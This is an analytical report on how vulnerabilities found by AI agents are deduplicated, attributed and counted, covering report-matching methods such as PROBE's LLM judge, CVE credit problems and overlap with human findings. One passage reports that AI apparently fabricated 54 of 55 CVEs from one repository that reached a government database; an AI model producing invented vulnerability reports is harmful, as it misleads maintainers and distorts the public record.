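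Software can also compare stacks by similarity instead of requiring an exact match. *GPTrace* (2025) does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. It needs only the stack and the memory-error report, which fuzzing already produces. A rival method compares full records of each run, and one phase of it would have taken nearly 4,000 hours of processor time on the same crashes.

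Comparing crashes doesn't help when a flaw doesn't cause one. For example, an agent may report that a website lets one customer read another's invoices, which leaves no stack trace to compare. Most findings from NOVA, an automated system built by security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, are of this kind. According to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*, only 8% of NOVA's findings fall into the categories that fuzzers handle well.

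### Locations and fixes

Every report should name a file and a line, so the next thing to compare is location, though a single file can hold several bugs. Two flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos model were in the same 3,684-line file of FFmpeg, a widely used video library. One was an overflow in a list of stream descriptions, and the other was the reuse of memory the program had already released. The same bug can also appear in more than one file. FreeBSD had the same faulty authentication code in two files, one for the kernel and one for ordinary programs.

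A reported location may not be in the software under test. Anthropic lists one flaw in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, as an overflow at line 827 of a file that belongs to the memory checker, which intercepted the faulty operation there. The checker could report the same line for an overflow in an unrelated project.

Matching by fix avoids some of these problems. An analyst applies the patch for one bug and reruns the test case for the other. If the test case no longer triggers the other bug, the two probably share a cause. Klees and colleagues counted nine bugs in a similar way, by looking for the change that stopped each input from crashing. For four inputs, they found such a change but couldn't see why it stopped the crash. A patch can move data around in memory and hide a bug without repairing it.

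The method also has to wait for a patch, which most of Anthropic's reported findings still lacked in November. Commits have to be examined, not just counted. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that checks agents' reports against bugs that maintainers later fixed, extracted 4,763 possible bugs from 4,296 bug-fixing commits, some of which had fixed more than one bug. A flaw may also need a second commit if the first fix was poor. The CVE Program lets the assigning organisation decide whether what remains is a new vulnerability or the old one.

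### PROBE's two-step matcher

For most agent findings, the practical choice is to have a language model read both reports and decide whether they describe the same bug. But a project with 1,000 reports has 499,500 pairs, and judging each would be slow and expensive. Paina and colleagues therefore discard most pairs with a cheap filter and send the rest to a model.

The filter computes six measures of similarity for each pair and keeps the pair if any one of them reaches its threshold.

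| Measure | What it compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line overlap | Line ranges, if both are in the same file | 0.02 |
| Description similarity | Titles and descriptions | 0.57 |
| Full-text similarity | Titles, descriptions and the start of the quoted code | 0.65 |
| Shared code words | Quoted code | 0.60 |
| Shared names | Names in the descriptions and quoted code | 0.10 |
| Shared calls | Functions that the quoted code calls | 0.22 |

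Line overlap is the number of lines both reports cover divided by the number that at least one covers. If one report points to lines 100–119 and the other to lines 115–134, they share five of 35 lines, so their overlap is 0.14, well above the threshold. The two similarity scores compare embeddings and have a maximum of 1.

The last three measures divide what the reports share by everything either contains, and they give rare words more weight. With *n* findings, a word that appears in *d* of them has the weight log((*n* + 1)/(*d* + 1)) + 1. Among 999 findings, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of 1, and one that appears in only nine has a weight of about 5.6. Sharing an unusual function name is therefore much better evidence of a match than sharing "value" or "result".

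Paina and colleagues used 3,770 pairs to set the filter's thresholds, aiming to discard as many pairs as possible while keeping all 217 that a model had judged to be duplicates. The filter kept 472 of 474 duplicates in a set of new pairs.

Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges the remaining pairs one at a time. It receives each report's description, line range and quoted code, but not the similarity scores or the rest of the program. It is prompted to decide whether fixing the root cause of either bug would also fix the other. In the image library, fixing the shared width function would fix both the PNG and the GIF overflow, so those two reports should match each other but not the TIFF report.

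The researchers tested the matcher on 307 findings from three projects, which form 17,177 same-project pairs. Experts had confirmed 67 of these pairs as matches. The filter kept 2.7% of the pairs, including all 67. Over five runs, the judge's precision (the share of its matches that were correct) averaged 98.8%, and its recall (the share of the 67 confirmed matches it found) averaged 97.6%. Each run found 65 or 66 of them and added at most one false match. When the judge was also run on all the discarded pairs, it rejected every one.

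These are very good results, but 67 matches is a small sample. A judge that finds 65 of them could plausibly have a true recall as low as 90%. The researchers had also tuned one threshold partly on the same three projects. PROBE covers ordinary bugs in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which prevent most memory errors. Overflows in C, where the crash and the cause are often far apart, may be harder to match.

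A separate check supports letting the judge see only the reports. Claude Opus 5, which had access to the whole program, agreed with the judge on 98.9% of 452 pairs of reports from another project. A person sided with the judge on all five disagreements. Matching costs about $5–8 per 1,000 findings.

Merging matched reports can also combine different bugs. Suppose report A describes the PNG overflow, report D describes the TIFF flaw, and a vague report V reads "the decoders don't check their input". A judge may match A with V and V with D, even though A and D describe different bugs. PROBE merges all reports connected by a chain of matches, so it would count all three as one bug. PROBE uses a stricter prompt, which requires a shared root cause, to remove duplicates from its list of maintainer-fixed bugs. This removed 44 of 2,501 entries.

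Removing duplicates changes the total far more when searches are repeated. Ten runs of one model produced 27,737 findings, which the matcher merged into 7,472 distinct ones. Adding up the runs would have given a total almost four times as high.

### Splitting reports and checking the judge

Galea Curmi and Wilde handle vague or combined reports by splitting each report into single claims, linked to the original, before matching them. They retrieve possible matches by file, line, title and description, and a separate pass assigns each claim to a known bug or proposes a new one. Models then review disputed cases, and they audit the complete list for bugs that should be merged or split. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software on Conduit, and they call this matching the hardest part of scaling up the study.

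The final audit can change the count a great deal. In a review of reports that the models had rejected, 84 groups of confirmed reports at first looked like new bugs, but only 27 remained after the audit. Most of the others repeated bugs already on the list.

The choice of judge also matters. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) used two Claude models to decide whether a code review had identified a known root cause. The researchers checked 25 cases where the models disagreed, and Opus 5.5 was right in 21 and Sonnet 4.6 in four. They also checked 25 cases where the models agreed, and both were right in all of them. Because the researchers deliberately chose many disagreements, these figures can't be combined into an overall accuracy. They do suggest that evaluators could limit manual review by running two judges and having a person read only the cases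 where they disagree.

In the Windows kernel study, model judges recognised all 48 reproductions of known defects as duplicates in every round, including those with different stacks. But all 48 were true duplicates, so a judge that always answered "duplicate" would have scored the same. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the judges would merge reports of different bugs.

In another test, the researchers gave a judge deliberately incorrect explanations of crashes. In five of 270 queries, the judge accepted the explanation because it had found a real defect, but not the one the explanation described. Taking the majority of three answers removed all five errors. A judge that checks only whether a report describes a real bug can make this mistake whenever two bugs are close together.

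### Rediscovering the bugs linked to Mythos

Nearby bugs also made automatic scoring unreliable in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026). The paper tested whether other models could find six bugs in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos or that public evidence linked to it. Three models each made three attempts at each bug, for a total of 54 attempts. Each model received the file or files containing the bug, but had no description of the bug and no internet access.

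A keyword grader might look for the file name, the function and terms such as "overflow", but those words can't distinguish the right bug from nearby bugs. Kimi K2 repeatedly reported problems in FreeBSD's authentication code, including mishandled names and sequence numbers, but never the overflow that FreeBSD had fixed. The two bugs in the same FFmpeg file also complicated grading. GPT-5.5 was assigned the memory-reuse bug but described the overflow in the list of stream descriptions, so it rediscovered one of the six bugs but failed the assigned task.

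David and Gervais therefore scored the attempts by hand. They counted a report as a match only if it identified the vulnerable location, the root cause, the attacker-controlled input and a plausible impact. By this standard, GPT-5.5 succeeded in five of its 18 attempts, Claude in one and Kimi K2 in none. The models submitted 53 candidates, many of them plausible, so a rule that accepted any flaw in the right file could have produced a far higher score.

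David and Gervais report GPT-5.5's result both as five successful attempts out of 18 and as three distinct bugs out of six, including one it found during the wrong task. Both figures are correct, but only the second is a count of bugs. The Claude result needs some caution because the study calls the model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier for Opus 4, a much older model.

### Duplicates that surface late

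An operator may not recognise duplicates until long after reporting them. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published lower counts than it had a month earlier for all reports to maintainers, reports it had sent directly, and reports that maintainers had acknowledged. It had discovered that many reported findings repeated its other findings, so it marked them as duplicates and removed them from the counts, along with some findings it had withdrawn.

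The earlier records showed little sign of this correction. In September, Garrity counted only two entries marked as duplicates among the 2,736 in Anthropic's public ledger, so removing the known duplicates then would have lowered the count by two. The fall in the totals between October and November understates the correction if Anthropic sent new reports during October, because those would have raised the totals.

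Anthropic uses "duplicate" in more than one sense. In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. On the page for an individual finding, it means that the issue was already known or that someone had reported it separately. An analyst should subtract repeats of the agent's own findings from its yield. A bug that someone else reported first can count toward the yield if the agent found it independently, but not toward the net yield.

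One entry can also describe more than one flaw. Anthropic has a single FreeBSD entry, with two CVE numbers, for an attack that combines two memory errors. Three FreeRDP advisories each list the same three entries, so carelessly joining the list of entries to the list of advisories would produce nine rows from three findings. CVE numbers that bundle many bugs cause a similar problem. A count based on these records should start from a list of flaws and attach the identifiers to it.

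### Flaws and exposures

Even when everyone agrees which reports match, the total can depend on what is counted. Over two months, NOVA examined 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities that its own validation process had confirmed. Of its 5,421 supply-chain findings in the groups of software packages it examined, 1,280 were flaws in the packages themselves and 4,141 were "downstream exposures", in which an application's code reaches a vulnerable package.

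The supply-chain total is 1,280 if we count only flaws, and 5,421 if we also count every affected application. If the 14,090 figure includes these exposures, leaving them out would reduce it to 9,949.

For 2,776 of the exposures, NOVA had a working demonstration that started from the application, which is much stronger evidence than a list of installed packages. A company that runs those applications needs to know about every exposure. But the number of exposures depends on how many applications the operator examines. Scanning another thousand applications that use the same packages could add a thousand exposures without finding a new flaw.

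The 1,280 is therefore the better figure for an agent's yield. The CVE Program's rules support this, since updating a faulty library does not count as fixing a new vulnerability in each product that uses it. But if a product could have used the library safely and didn't, its own code is at fault and it should get a separate CVE number. Some of the 4,141 exposures may be of this kind, so 1,280 could be slightly low.

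### How matching errors change the count

Suppose an agent files 1,000 reports about 600 bugs, having reported 400 of them twice and 200 once. A perfect matcher makes 400 merges and leaves 600 bugs. Each missed match adds one to the count, and each false match normally removes one:

count = reports − correct merges − false merges

If the matcher misses 40 of the true matches and makes 40 false ones, the total is 1,000 − 360 − 40 = 600 bugs. This total is correct, but the list includes 40 bugs twice and omits 40 others. These errors would matter more in an estimate of how many bugs remain, because that calculation depends on the matches themselves.

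The result also depends on the number of reports per project, as PROBE's error rates show. With a recall of 97.6%, PROBE would miss about ten of the 400 matches. In its worst validation run, it wrongly matched one of the 17,110 pairs that described different bugs. At that rate, the expected number of false matches is less than one if the 1,000 reports are spread evenly over 100 projects, because there are only 4,500 pairs to compare. If all the reports concern one project, there are 499,500 pairs and about 29 expected false matches.

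| | Missed matches | False matches | Resulting count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect matching | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| 40 errors of each kind | 40 | 40 | 600 |
| PROBE's rates, 100 projects | 10 | 0 | 610 |
| PROBE's rates, one project | 10 | 29 | 581 |

The same matcher overcounts in one case and undercounts in the other. Its precision in the single large project would be about 93% rather than 98.8%, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of reports, while the number of true matches does not. This assumes that a random pair of reports is as likely to be mistaken for a match in a large project as in PROBE's three projects.

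An analyst can measure both errors by hand on the actual reports. Reading 100 randomly chosen merges gives an estimate of the share that are false. Missed matches are easier to find in a sample of pairs that passed the first filter but that the judge rejected than in a sample from the whole collection, where almost no pairs are duplicates.

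## Telling AI discoveries from human ones in public records

Operators know which bugs their own agents found, but outsiders have to infer this from public records. Outside estimates of AI's share of the vulnerabilities published in 2026 range from about 0.5% to 3%, largely because analysts disagree about which clues to accept and how much of the work AI must have done for a bug to count as an AI discovery.

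### Clues to the finder

A CVE record has an optional credit field, where the publishing organisation can name whoever found the flaw. There is no standard tag for AI, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The record for a flaw found by AI may credit the model or only the person who sent the report.

Advisories and code changes sometimes explain how someone found a flaw. The finder's employer is a weaker clue. An analyst who counts every flaw credited to Anthropic's staff as an AI discovery will include any the staff found by hand and miss those that other companies found with Anthropic's models.

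Vendors also make statements about whole groups of flaws. According to FOSS Force's *Fresh Eyes on Old Code* (2026), Microsoft said in May that MDASH, a system of more than 100 agents, had helped its researchers find 16 flaws in Windows networking and authentication code. Such statements can reveal AI work that individual records omit, but "helped" doesn't specify how much of the work the agents did.

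Garrity combines several of these clues in a public list of CVEs he can trace to Anthropic. He uses CVE records, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel commits and Anthropic's ledger, and reads advisories by hand to find more. By 9 November 2026 his list had 442 CVEs, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year. A week earlier, Anthropic's dashboard had counted only 230 CVE records. Part of the difference is probably because the dashboard covers the company's scans of open-source code, while Garrity's list covers anything attributable to Anthropic.

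### The published counts

The Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, a university project, is trying to measure what share of new vulnerabilities AI finds. It marks the CVEs it attributes to agentic AI and updates its figures continuously. In June 2026 the Swedish news site etn.se reported 361 such CVEs, or about 2% of new CVEs at the time. An analyst at the security firm Zenity considered this a lower bound, because records lag behind discoveries and it is often unclear which reports involved AI.

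The Berkeley figure of 2% probably describes a period shorter than the first half of the year. If 361 CVEs are 2% of the total, the total is about 18,000. But VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* puts the 495 newly exploited CVEs at 1.4% of all those published in the half-year, which implies a total of roughly 35,000. The 361 would be about 1% of that.

VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities "attributed to AI-assisted discovery" for the half-year, or about 3% of the total. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, this count combines Garrity's Anthropic list with data from the Berkeley project, so it doesn't independently confirm Berkeley's figures. Garrity had traced only 126 published CVEs to Anthropic's Project Glasswing at that point, so at least 935 must have come from Berkeley, over two and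 a half times the 361 reported in June. Either Berkeley had added many entries since then or VulnCheck accepted a wider category than agentic AI.

Other security vendors have much lower counts. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* counts 60 to 65 flaws, including only those for which the vendor credits AI in the advisory or CVE record. *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* (Verma, 2026) compares 186 AI-discovered CVEs with all 40,323 published in 2026 up to late July.

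| Count | What it includes | Date or period | CVEs | Share of all CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | Vendor credits AI in the record or advisory | Undated | 60–65 | Not given |
| Verma | "AI-discovered" | 2026 to late July | 186 | 0.5% |
| Berkeley, in etn.se | Attributed to agentic AI | June 2026 | 361 | About 2% |
| VulnCheck | Attributed to AI-assisted discovery | First half of 2026 | 1,061 | 3% |
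| Garrity | Traceable to Anthropic | 2026 to 9 November | 442 | 0.5% |

Verma and VulnCheck cover almost the same months, but one total is nearly six times the other. Anyone quoting such a figure should also state the counting rule behind it.

### Google's comparison

Google's threat analysts were more interested in what kinds of flaws AI finds. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) separates the flaws it identifies as likely AI-discovered from all others. This rule allows for a judgement of probability, where Sonatype's requires an explicit credit. The study draws on disclosures from January 2025 to August 2026. Help Net Security gives the main results, with risk ratings that are Google's own:

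| | Likely found by AI | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |

Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine, so the flaws in the first column are more serious on average. But this doesn't show that agents are better than people at finding serious flaws. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google thinks the difference is largely due to researchers pointing their agents at critical infrastructure more than at software in general.

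Google also says that public data undercounts AI discoveries, so some of them must be in the "all others" column. Suppose they make up 10% of that column, and half of them allow remote code execution. They then account for five of the 26 percentage points, and the rate among human discoveries is 21 out of 90, or 23%. In that case, the hidden AI discoveries make the two groups look slightly more alike than they are. The error could also go the other way if companies mostly mention AI when it has found something impressive, because the recognised AI discoveries would then be more serious than the hidden ones.

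### Misleading credits

CVE-2026-34197 is a flaw in ActiveMQ, Apache's messaging software. According to *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026), Naveen Sunkavally found it after giving Claude a couple of basic prompts, and described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". An analyst who relied only on the finder's name would count it as a human discovery. Claude's role is known only because Sunkavally chose to talk about it.

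Public records can also overstate how many vulnerabilities AI agents find. The security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and concluded that AI had made up 54 of them. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the entries still reached the US government's vulnerability database. A search for CVEs linked to AI could count all 54 as discoveries, even though none is a real vulnerability.

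### Late and missing CVE numbers

Vulnerabilities are published some time after they are found, and in 2026 that delay was long compared with the time the main programmes had been running. Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak followed in May (CyberScoop, *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs*, 2026). A count for the first half of the year therefore covers at most three months of their work, and many of the flaws found in those months were still under embargo. Sonatype compared the 60 to 65 public CVEs it counted with more than 3,200 flaws that vendors said they had found but not yet disclosed, about 53 for each public one. The vendors' figure may include false positives, but even if half were wrong, the public record would contain only a small part of the total.

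Later counts will correct some of this. Garrity's count of CVEs traceable to Anthropic rose from 126 in his half-year report to 442 in November, and some of the additions were probably flaws that Claude had found before July.

Other discoveries will never appear in public records. Some browser makers create no CVE identifiers for flaws they find themselves, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Cloud companies often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE, since customers have nothing to install. In 2024 Microsoft and Google said they would issue CVEs for critical flaws in their cloud services, but the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, objects that letting providers choose what to disclose distorts the public data.

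These omissions probably affect AI discoveries more than human ones. A vendor can run an agent on its own code continuously and fix the flaws it finds without disclosing them, while an outside researcher who reports a flaw usually wants a public record of it. If so, AI's share of CVEs will be lower than its share of all fixed flaws.

### What "AI-assisted" includes

A researcher may use AI for the whole search or only to tidy up the English in the report. Suppose an analyst could learn exactly how people found 100 flaws:

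| AI's part in the work | Flaws | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| An agent searched the code and found the flaw | 5 | 5 |
| A person directed a model, which pointed out the flaw | 15 | 20 |
| A person found the flaw after a model explained the code | 30 | 50 |
| A person found the flaw and a model wrote the report | 40 | 90 |
| None | 10 | 100 |

AI's share of these 100 flaws is 5%, 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on where the analyst draws the line. A sensible rule for estimating what agents find is to count the first two rows, which include any flaw that a model was the first to point out. The ActiveMQ flaw would count under this rule. An estimate limited to autonomous search would count only the first row.

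Real records seldom contain enough detail to apply either rule. Almost all the reports curl received in April 2026 involved AI to some degree, so the broadest definition would count nearly every accepted report as an AI discovery, while a rule based on credits might count hardly any. The labels on published totals are also unreliable, because one firm may use "AI-discovered" for the same findings that another calls "AI-assisted".

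### 23,000 candidates and 126 CVEs

VulnCheck's half-year report compared the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had announced with the 126 CVEs that had resulted from them. That is about one CVE per 180 findings, but this ratio does not show what share of the findings were real, because the two numbers come from opposite ends of a long process and neither is the number of real vulnerabilities found.

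Outside firms had not yet reviewed most of the 23,000 candidates. The count of 126 CVEs excludes confirmed flaws that were still unreported or unfixed, fixes that never received a CVE, and records without the credit Garrity needed to trace them. The 1,726 candidates that the firms had judged valid by 22 May, minus any duplicates, are a better starting point for an estimate. The 1,726 figure is almost 14 times the CVE count.

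### Firefox 150

Even a complete and correctly credited list of CVEs wouldn't give the number of bugs. Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find into a few "rollup" CVEs. In Firefox 150, released in April 2026, three of these covered 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in all. Mozilla had announced 271 bugs found with Claude Mythos Preview. When readers noticed the difference, Mozilla explained that its security team also uses fuzzing, manual inspection and other models, which accounted for the other 45.

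The three CVEs can't be sorted into AI and human ones. They cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, and no combination of those numbers adds up to the 271 bugs that Mythos found, so at least one CVE must also include bugs that Mythos didn't find. Labelling all three "AI" would credit Mythos with 45 bugs too many, and leaving them out would miss all 271 of its bugs.

Mozilla also credited Anthropic directly with three other CVEs, each for a single bug that Anthropic's researchers had reported earlier. An analyst counting CVEs would see three from Anthropic's reports and three from Mozilla's internal search, although Mozilla's three cover more than 100 times as many bugs.

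Some of the 271 bugs are weaker evidence of a vulnerability than others. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low, and it describes low-rated bugs, such as safe crashes, as far from causing harm to users. A strict count might exclude those 11, leaving 260. Mozilla bases its high ratings on symptoms such as illegal memory access, because it generally doesn't build an attack to see whether a bug is exploitable.

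### Reading AI's effect from CVE volume

Some analysts ignore credits and count the CVEs a vendor publishes. If the number jumps after the vendor starts using agents, they attribute the increase to AI. This method can pick up uncredited discoveries, which is an advantage because the credits are so poor.

In spring 2026 Garrity compared vendors' totals for the year to date with the year before. Chrome's had risen by 563%, Apache's by 170% and Mozilla's by 157%. CVEs issued through GitHub were up 476%. GitHub said that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%, which rules out a single prolific tool or user as the cause. Garrity thinks AI is the most likely explanation for Chrome's increase, but he had no confirmation of which tools Google used.

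Epoch AI has some of the best evidence of this type. Emberson's *Disclosed CVEs* (2026) found that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) reports 21 organisations and a June figure of about 1,500. Because the count is limited to these organisations, new cataloguing elsewhere can't explain the jump, and software doesn't grow 3.5-fold in a few months. Epoch attributes the increase to AI. It seems right that AI raised the number of disclosures, but it is much harder to say how many of the flaws AI found.

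CVE volume was already rising quickly before agents were common. FOSS Force cites a US government figure of 263% growth in submissions between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were almost a third higher than a year earlier, barely above that trend. By August, disclosures were well above it. Google counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, whereas growth of 29% a year from January would have produced only about 5,900. The difference of about 4,900 reflects AI and everything else that changed.

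Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) lists some of those other changes, namely wider cataloguing by GitHub and VulnCheck, which also added old records, and open-source projects getting their first serious security review. Published counts can also dip when the people who process reports are on holiday. New products bring new flaws, and Google counted more than 1,500 disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software alone. Reports of invented flaws, such as those JFrog found, also add to the total.

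A vendor can change its CVE count without finding any more bugs. If Mozilla had given each of the 316 bugs in Firefox 150 its own CVE, it would have published 313 more CVEs for the same release. Mozilla's 157% increase in CVEs is therefore a very poor measure of how many more bugs it found.

Forecasts are no better as a baseline. The security organisation FIRST raised its forecast for 2026 to about 66,000 CVEs after a busy start to the year, but the total had passed 93,000 by early November. The extra 27,000 don't measure AI's contribution, because FIRST had already allowed for some AI discoveries and may have been wrong about the number from other sources.

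Microsoft's case shows that the direct and indirect methods can give very different estimates. Its monthly security update covered 206 flaws in June, a record at the time, then 622 in July and about 964 in September. Its May statement about MDASH accounted for 16. These figures leave a very wide range for the number its agents found over the summer, which only Microsoft's internal records could narrow.

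A comparison group would improve the indirect method. Suppose a vendor that adopts agents goes from 100 CVEs to 300, while similar vendors without agents go from 100 to 140. Subtracting the other vendors' increase of 40 from the first vendor's increase of 200 gives 160, which is a better estimate of the agents' effect. But outside researchers may be using AI on the other vendors' products, in which case the subtraction removes part of what the analyst wants to measure.

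### Finding a clean human baseline

The same problem affects any comparison between agents and people. Suppose an analyst takes 100 bugs that people reported in 2026 and checks how many an agent also finds, but a model had pointed out 30 of the 100. The agent finds 24 of those 30, because similar models tend to notice similar things, and 14 of the 70 that people found unaided. The analyst would conclude that the agent finds 38% of what people find, when the correct figure is 20% (14 of 70).

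The size of this error is unknown for any real set of 2026 reports, because few reporters say what tools they used. Even a review led by a person may have involved AI. For example, the Trail of Bits engineer who spent a week on curl in June was working in cooperation with OpenAI.

One solution is to use older bugs. Those reported before 2024 should be almost free of AI involvement, and those from 2024 mostly so, but from 2025 onwards an analyst needs evidence about each source. Mozilla had tried auditing code with models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5, but false positives made this impractical on a large scale, and its successful work with agents dates from 2026. etn.se dates AI's arrival as a bug hunter to autumn 2025, although some AI discoveries are older, including the 26 that Google reported in 2024 and the ones XBOW submitted up to mid-2025. However, descriptions of old bugs may be in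 a model's training data, so an agent could be recalling a bug rather than discovering it.

The alternative is to compare AI findings with recent human work whose methods are documented. The security firm Forescout manually analysed OpenNDS, a program that manages logins to public Wi-Fi, before trying AI tools on it. The tools found four unknown flaws, one of which the manual analysis had missed. Forescout can make this comparison without guessing from credits because it knows what its analysts did. To estimate how much an agent's findings overlap with a team's, a firm would also need to record which code the team read and for how long, then check how many of the team's bugs the agent finds without being told about them.

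## Measuring overlap with bugs that people reported or fixed

Few firms record which code their analysts read and for how long, so most estimates of overlap rely on bugs that people have already reported or fixed. An evaluator can look up an agent's findings in public records, count the times someone else found a bug first, or run the agent on an old version of the code and see which of its findings maintainers fixed later.

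Any of these comparisons can produce two percentages. Suppose an agent finds 200 bugs in a project, people find 50, and 10 bugs are in both sets. The overlap is 5% of the agent's findings (its precision) and 20% of the people's (its recall). Precision helps show how much of the agent's work is new, and recall shows how much of the people's work the agent could have done. An estimate should give both, because one can be high while the other is low.

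### Checking findings against the public record

The simplest procedure is to search public sources for each finding. The analyst needs a dated list of findings, a set of sources such as CVE records and bug trackers, a rule for matching the two, and a date for the search. Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst* reports such a search for NOVA, the automated system that examined 3,915 open-source projects in two months. Of NOVA's 14,090 findings, 85 (0.6%) matched vulnerabilities in public sources, and most of those became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them.

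Unit 42 calls the other 14,005 findings previously unreported, but the search can show only that they weren't public. Someone may have reported some of them privately. The overlap could also be low because NOVA examined code that nobody else does, because many of its findings aren't real, or because the search missed matches.

The results for each group of projects help to test the idea that the code was neglected:

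| Language or ecosystem | Projects | Findings | Findings per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,636 | 3,281 | 2 |
| JavaScript/TypeScript | 2,197 | 2,836 | 1.3 |
| PHP | 17 | 2,740 | 161 |
| C/C++ | 39 | 1,925 | 49 |
| Java/JVM | 14 | 1,784 | 127 |
| Ruby, Python, Lua, Perl and other | 12 | 1,524 | 127 |

Neglect could plausibly explain many of the Go and JavaScript findings, which came from thousands of packages with one or two findings each. It is a less plausible explanation for the other 82 projects, which produced 57% of the findings. The PHP, Java and C/C++ groups include many large web platforms, enterprise servers and system software, which other researchers are more likely to examine. Even if all 85 matches were in these 82 projects, they would make up only 1.1% of the projects' 7,973 findings.

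False findings alone can't explain the low overlap either. NOVA builds a working demonstration of each flaw and replays it in a clean environment. This is good evidence that the software behaves as described, but weaker evidence that a maintainer would call the behaviour a vulnerability. If half the findings were false and all 85 matches were real, the overlap would still be only 1.2% of the real findings. If nine in ten were false, it would be 6%.

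Weak matching could also lower the measured overlap. Unit 42 doesn't describe its matching method, and public advisories often give too little detail to identify the faulty code. If the search found only one in ten of the true matches, there would be 850 matches, or 6% of the findings. If half the findings were also false, the overlap would be 12% of the valid findings. The total number of findings may also include NOVA's 4,141 downstream exposures, which seldom have their own public entries. Leaving them out would raise the measured overlap from 0.6% to 0.9%.

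The remaining explanation is that most of the findings were new to the public record, which the design of the search made likely. NOVA scanned current code, so it could not find flaws that had been fixed before the scan. It may also have avoided known flaws that were still unfixed. A diagram described in The DropTimes' *Unit 42 Says AI System Found 14,090 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* shows that an agent writes a "cve landscape" file for each project before the search begins.

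The matches therefore had to come mainly from flaws that other people made public soon after NOVA found them. If the scan ended shortly before the results appeared on 4 August 2026, other people had only a few weeks to publish the same flaws, and many of their reports from those weeks would still have been under embargo.

New findings and a short wait together most likely explain the 0.6%, but outsiders can't test this because, as Help Net Security pointed out, Unit 42 has not named any affected projects, published any CVE numbers or said when it reported any of the flaws.

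The 85 matches may include flaws that other groups found with AI, so they don't measure overlap with people alone. Unit 42 takes the matches as a sign that many organisations are now scanning open-source software.

Unit 42 also omits the number of vulnerabilities that others published in these projects over the same weeks. NOVA found half of them if there were 170, but 1% if there were 8,500. Anyone with the list of projects could count them fairly easily. An operator could also repeat the search for matches after three, six and twelve months, since other people's work will probably make some of the unmatched findings public.

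### Fixes that came before the report

Sometimes a maintainer fixes a bug before the agent's operator reports it, which suggests that someone else found it too. In September 2026, Garrity counted 18 such cases among the findings whose details Anthropic had revealed in its public ledger.

The rate depends on which findings the 18 are divided by. The ledger then listed 202 findings as fixed and another 2,096 as reported but not confirmed as fixed. If the 202 were the revealed findings, about 9% of them had a fix before the report. But Anthropic often reveals a finding because a patch exists, so patched bugs are overrepresented in this group. Dividing by all 2,298 findings gives 0.8%, which is probably too low because outsiders can't see the patch dates of most of them.

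Some of the ledger's 245 withdrawn findings may also be collisions, because Anthropic withdraws a finding if it repeats a known issue. Outsiders can't tell how many are.

An early fix doesn't always mean that a person found the bug. In June, Garrity cited an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, another company that uses AI to look for vulnerabilities, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. A maintainer may also remove a bug by accident while rewriting the code around it. Some very short gaps may come from errors in the dates. Anthropic used Pacific Time in its August update and later switched to UTC, which moved some dates by a day.

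The date of discovery matters as well as the date of the report. Suppose an agent finds a flaw on 1 March and its operator reports it on 1 July. If the maintainer fixed it on 1 May, the agent found a live vulnerability that someone else also found within two months, so the flaw counts toward the agent's yield but not its net yield at two months. If the maintainer fixed it on 1 February instead, the agent was reading an outdated copy of the code, and the flaw should not count toward its yield of current vulnerabilities. Anthropic's pages for individual findings now include a "discovered or logged" date, which helps separate these cases.

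Slow reporting also raises the number of collisions. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its candidates at its pace so far, and he expects more of them to be fixed by the time they are reported. If other people find and fix 2% of the remaining bugs each month, about 2% of the findings reported after one month will already have a fix, compared with 11% after six months and 22% after a year. Two operators with equally original findings could therefore have very different collision rates, so an analyst should compare findings reported after the same delay.

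### Duplicate verdicts on bounty platforms

On a bounty platform, the recipient marks a report as a duplicate if it already knows about the flaw. The best public example for an agent is XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* (2025), which gives the outcomes of nearly 1,060 reports that the company's agent produced for programmes on HackerOne.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved (fixed) | 130 |
| Triaged (accepted, mostly without a fix) | 303 |
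| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

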